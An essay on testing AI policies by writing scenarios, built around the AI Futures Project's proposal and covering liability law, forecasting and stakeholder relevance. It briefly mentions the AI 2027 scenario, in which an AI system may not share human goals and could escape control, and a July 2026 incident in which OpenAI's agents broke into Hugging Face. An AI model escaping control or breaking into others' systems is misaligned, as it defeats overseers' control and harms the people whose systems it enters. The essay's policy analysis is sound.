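The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, they should ask what would happen next and whether every actor is following its incentives. The group thinks many proposals would fail this test. For example, a call to "beat China" to AGI leaves open what the winner should do during the year before China catches up.

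Writing out a scenario can reveal missing factors. One of the group's examples is the belief that governments can respond to AGI with retraining, as they did to earlier kinds of automation. Someone who writes out the story has to ask whether AI will soon be able to do the new jobs too, the factor that could reverse the labour ministry's decision. The group also found a gap in its own plans while writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. Much of the technology each country would need to check the other's compliance did not exist, so the group added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it.

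But how a policy is judged depends on the scenario used to test it. The group considers a law that would make AI developers strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. It tests this law in the scenario of *AI 2027*, where a leading American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not share human goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The American company can continue and risk losing control of the system, or stop and lose its lead. The group concludes that liability might have prevented some risky products earlier but does not help resolve this dilemma.

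The scenario leads to that conclusion because it contains two companies, their governments and an AI system that might escape control, and the decisive events happen too fast for a lawsuit. Insurers, courts and injured customers play no part in the crisis, so a policy that works through them can't affect the outcome.

The same liability law would look more useful if the test started from the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies survived and the courts were functioning, so Hugging Face could have claimed damages, and the prospect of paying them might have led OpenAI to secure its tests better. Testing a policy against a single scenario therefore can't distinguish a useless policy from one that addresses a danger the scenario leaves out. The example doesn't show that liability is a good answer to the dilemma in *AI 2027*.

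The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It says that a critic may reject the scenario as implausible, for instance because they worry more about people misusing AI, and that discussing which futures are plausible is part of the purpose. It also warns that writers may become attached to one scenario or overestimate its likelihood after imagining it in detail, as happened to Tetlock's experts. It therefore recommends policies that would work in many plausible futures, and it regards passing the test as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid.

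Writing more scenarios helps only if they include different factors. Ten stories about the same two companies could vary the date of superintelligence and the size of China's lag without giving the courts a role. The group's role-playing exercises have the same limit. Players follow the incentives of their assigned roles, so nobody finds out what a judge would do unless someone plays one. A stricter test would let a critic of the policy choose the factors for one scenario and a supporter choose them for another. If the policy failed in the first and worked in the second, they could compare the two lists to see which factor made the difference.

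### Relevance and the user's purpose

Many planners would reply that there is no correct list of factors, because relevance depends on who is asking and why. Cairns and Wright want planners to develop scenarios with the community that "owns" the issue and to combine outside expertise with local knowledge. They also argue that what counts as a good outcome depends on context. On this view, a trade union and a chip manufacturer asking about AI in 2035 should choose different factors, and little overlap between their lists would not mean that either had made a mistake.

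The planners are right about this, so two teams should compare their selections only if they are working for the same user on the same question. But once a team has stated its purpose, researchers can test much of what it says about relevance. If the union wants to protect its members' wages, they can check whether adding a factor changes which of its bargaining strategies looks best. If the union leaves out immigration because it expects immigration to have little effect on wages in its industry, they can test that causal claim too.

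The union can also check whether its members agree with its officials about what matters. Cairns and Wright want planners to ask who gains and who loses in each scenario, and through which mechanisms of power, because the people who commission scenarios often differ from those who live with the consequences. Suppose a ministry says it aims to help displaced office workers, and 50 such workers choose the factors they think matter. The ministry has probably failed by its own standard if it ignored the cost of housing and most of the workers chose it because they can't afford to move to where the new jobs are.

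No test can show that the ministry should care more about office workers than about tax revenue, because that is a value judgement. A team could exploit this by redefining its purpose after a failure and claiming that the scenarios were never meant to cover what went wrong. To rule out that excuse, the team has to publish in advance its purpose and the options it is comparing.

A team can turn each decision to leave out a factor into a forecast. For example, a ministry might give a 0.9 probability that changes in immigration will not alter its ranking of three retraining schemes before 2032. In 2032 it can repeat the calculation with the actual immigration figures and see whether the ranking changes. A team that makes 20 such forecasts at 0.9 should expect about two to fail, and if eight fail, it was far too confident about what it could leave out. It can't make such a forecast for a factor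 it never thought of, but it can state a probability that something outside its list will change the ranking.
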